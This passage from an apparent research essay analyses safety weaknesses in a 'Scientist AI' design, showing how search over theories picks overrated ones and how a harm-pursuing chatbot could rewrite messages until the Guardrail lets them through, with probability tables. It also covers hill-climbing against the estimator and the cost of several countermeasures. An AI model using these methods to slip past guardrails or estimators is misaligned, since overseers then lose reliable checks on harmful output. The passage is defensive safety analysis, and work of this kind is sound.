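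The Scaffold can also withhold an answer when uncertainty is large. This doesn't help if the uncertainty is estimated from the Predictor's own probabilities, because the search favors theories for which those probabilities are confident but wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, a separate estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates. This estimator could catch some of these cases. But if the Scaffold ranked candidates after correcting for the estimated error, the search would favor candidates whose error the estimator underestimates.

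### Wrong theories and steered outcomes

A search that ranks theories by estimated probability can pick an overrated theory, and a laboratory might waste a year on it, but the search's mistakes needn't favor any particular outcome. Across many searches, some would make a drug look better than it is and others would make it look worse. A system steers when its answers keep pushing the world toward one outcome, and it can do this only if one of its steps depends on outcomes.

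When the Scaffold ranks candidates by predicted harm, its choice depends on outcomes by design, and it tends to err toward candidates that look safer than they are.

An untrusted generator can also bias the result through the theories it proposes. Suppose the Predictor's errors are equally likely to favor any theory, but 90% of the 10,000 theories in the pool support a policy that the generator was trained to promote. If none of the theories deserves near certainty, the search returns a theory wrongly rated as nearly certain that supports the policy 57% of the time, and one that opposes it 6% of the time, even though neither the Predictor nor the ranking rule favors either side. If the estimator were exact, the generator couldn't bias the result this way, but it could still leave out the right theory.

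Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, examines another choice in the Scaffold, how to pick among several self-consistent forecasts. If a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, for example, forecasts of 10% and 90% might each be accurate once her investors read them. Heitzig argues that any rule for picking one gives the system discretion, which a capable system could learn to use for its own ends.

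Heitzig proposes instead that the system report a range set in advance by a rule. For simple forecasts, and under a mild assumption about how people react, one end of the range is the probability if the system gives no answer. The other end is the value reached by repeatedly estimating the probability if the system announced its previous forecast. If the first is 30% and the second is 10%, the system reports 10% to 30%. This omits the self-consistent forecast of 90%, so Heitzig also gives a version that includes every self-consistent value. Here it would report 10% to 90%, which is fairer but much less useful. Both versions remove the choice but still rely on the Predictor to estimate how people would react.

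### Whether search can coordinate the errors

The safety theorem in the 2026 paper covers harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues argue that reliably producing such mistakes takes optimization "guided by a signal of proximity", which the Predictor's training doesn't provide. A search at run time could provide that signal. It could then find the errors that a harmful plan depends on, even though it wouldn't change the errors the Predictor makes.

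In their chatbot example, a harmful plan has to pass the Guardrail on 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, and 1% of Predictors make any given mistake. Suppose the chatbot is pursuing the harm and can rewrite each harmful message until the Guardrail accepts a version. If the Predictor's errors on different versions and turns are independent, the results are:

| Versions tried per turn | At least one passes on a given turn | Share of Predictors that let the whole plan through |
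|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 9.6% | About 10⁻¹⁰²⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 63% | About 10⁻¹⁹⁸⁰ |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 65% |

With 1,000 versions per turn, most Predictors let the whole plan through, even though their errors are uncoordinated. The table probably exaggerates the danger, because versions of the same message are similar, so a Predictor that catches one is likely to catch many of the others.

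The theorem's inequality would still hold, but with this chatbot in the deployment, most Predictors would count as dangerous, so the bound would offer no useful protection. This is an inference from the paper's definitions. It doesn't undermine the theorem's intended use, because Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and agentic scaffolds from their guarantees.

An ordinary search for the most probable theory doesn't coordinate errors in this way, because nothing in it favors theories that advance a plan. Coordination requires a persistent aim, many attempts, and some feedback about which ones worked.

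Detailed feedback makes such a search much easier. Suppose an argument has ten places where the generator can choose among ten phrasings, and the estimator wrongly approves only one of the ten billion combinations. Blind guessing would take billions of attempts. But if each phrasing from that combination raises the score, the generator can improve one place at a time and finish within 100 attempts. The Scaffold could therefore show the generator only whether an argument passed, although this would also slow down legitimate searches. The N × ε limit doesn't apply to a search that revises its candidates in response to scores, because the candidates are no longer independent draws.

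The limit on total risk across a deployment wouldn't solve the problem if the total is a sum of the same underestimated risks. The Scaffold could instead count some risk for every attempt, including rejected ones, so that long searches reach the limit. This would also penalize users who rephrase a question for innocent reasons.

### Design measures and their costs

These arguments suggest several other measures. They are inferences from theory and from experiments on other systems, not results from a working Scientist AI.

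The most reliable remedy is to compute likelihoods wherever possible. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) describes an agent that does this while trying to work out a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks. A language model proposes rules in English, starting with five for each of seven families of attributes, such as color or stacking. It then translates each rule into code, which the agent runs on the scenes to compute how well the rule fits. The agent keeps a weighted set of 25 rules instead of only the best one, and chooses the next scene by its expected information gain. The language model can still mistranslate a rule, but people can inspect the code. The main drawback is that the method covers a narrower range of theories, since many theories about history or mental illness would be hard to turn into programs that predict data.

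When a network estimates the likelihood, the safety margin should grow with the number of candidates. Bengio and colleagues propose margins based on the Predictor's approximation error. If the error on one query exceeds the margin with probability β, the chance that this happens on at least one of N queries can be as high as N × β. The table shows how large the margin has to be, in standard deviations of the error, for a 95% chance that no candidate is overrated by more than the margin, assuming independent errors.

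| N | Gaussian errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 161 |

With Gaussian errors, widening the margin has little downside at first. Suppose the Scaffold withholds any answer that might add 0.5 nats of risk, and the standard deviation of its risk estimates is 0.1 nats. With 1,000 candidates, the margin is 0.39 nats, so only answers with an estimated extra risk below 0.11 nats can pass. With a million candidates, the margin is 0.53 nats, and the Scaffold has to withhold everything. With heavy-tailed errors, it has to withhold everything even with 1,000 candidates. An operator who doesn't know how heavy the error tail is can't choose the right margin for a large search.

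The operator can also search with one estimator and use another to decide whether to accept the winner. If their errors are independent, the chance of accepting a confidently wrong theory from a pool of 10,000 falls from 63% to about 0.006%. If the second estimator shares a tenth of the first one's errors, the chance is about 6%. A copy of the same network would share all of them. The safety analysis in the 2026 paper uses one Predictor for both answers and harm estimates, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest filtering harmful queries with another instance of the same system. Training a different estimator would add a second training run and might require splitting the data. The operator also has to limit retries, because a search that continues until a theory passes the second estimator selects for that estimator's errors too.

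Fresh data can expose an overrated winner regardless of how many candidates it beat. Suppose the winner predicts a positive result 90% of the time, while a rival predicts the correct rate of 50%. Each new observation then favors the rival by an average of 0.51 nats, so about twenty observations cancel a scoring error of 10 nats. Neither the generator nor the scorer can have used these observations before, so the operator has to hold back training data or pay for new experiments.

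The ban on training signals that depend on consequences also rules out choosing among versions of the Predictor by their errors after deployment. A laboratory can therefore reject a theory that fails its test, but it can't use the failure to choose another version of the Predictor from the same training run. It can add the result to the dataset for a later run.

All of these measures work better if the Scaffold records N. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol that logs every hypothesis an AI agent generates, the agent's initial and final belief in it, and whether it ended up supported, refuted or dormant. The initial beliefs overlapped heavily across the three groups, so they would have been a poor basis for choosing a winner. The final beliefs differed clearly between the groups, but they are the agent's own reports and don't prove that its conclusions were right.

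Logging candidates is easy, but the count can be too low. A reasoning model may consider and discard many theories before it writes one down, and the log would not include those. If an operator reruns a disappointing search with a new prompt and keeps the best result overall, N has to include the candidates from both searches.
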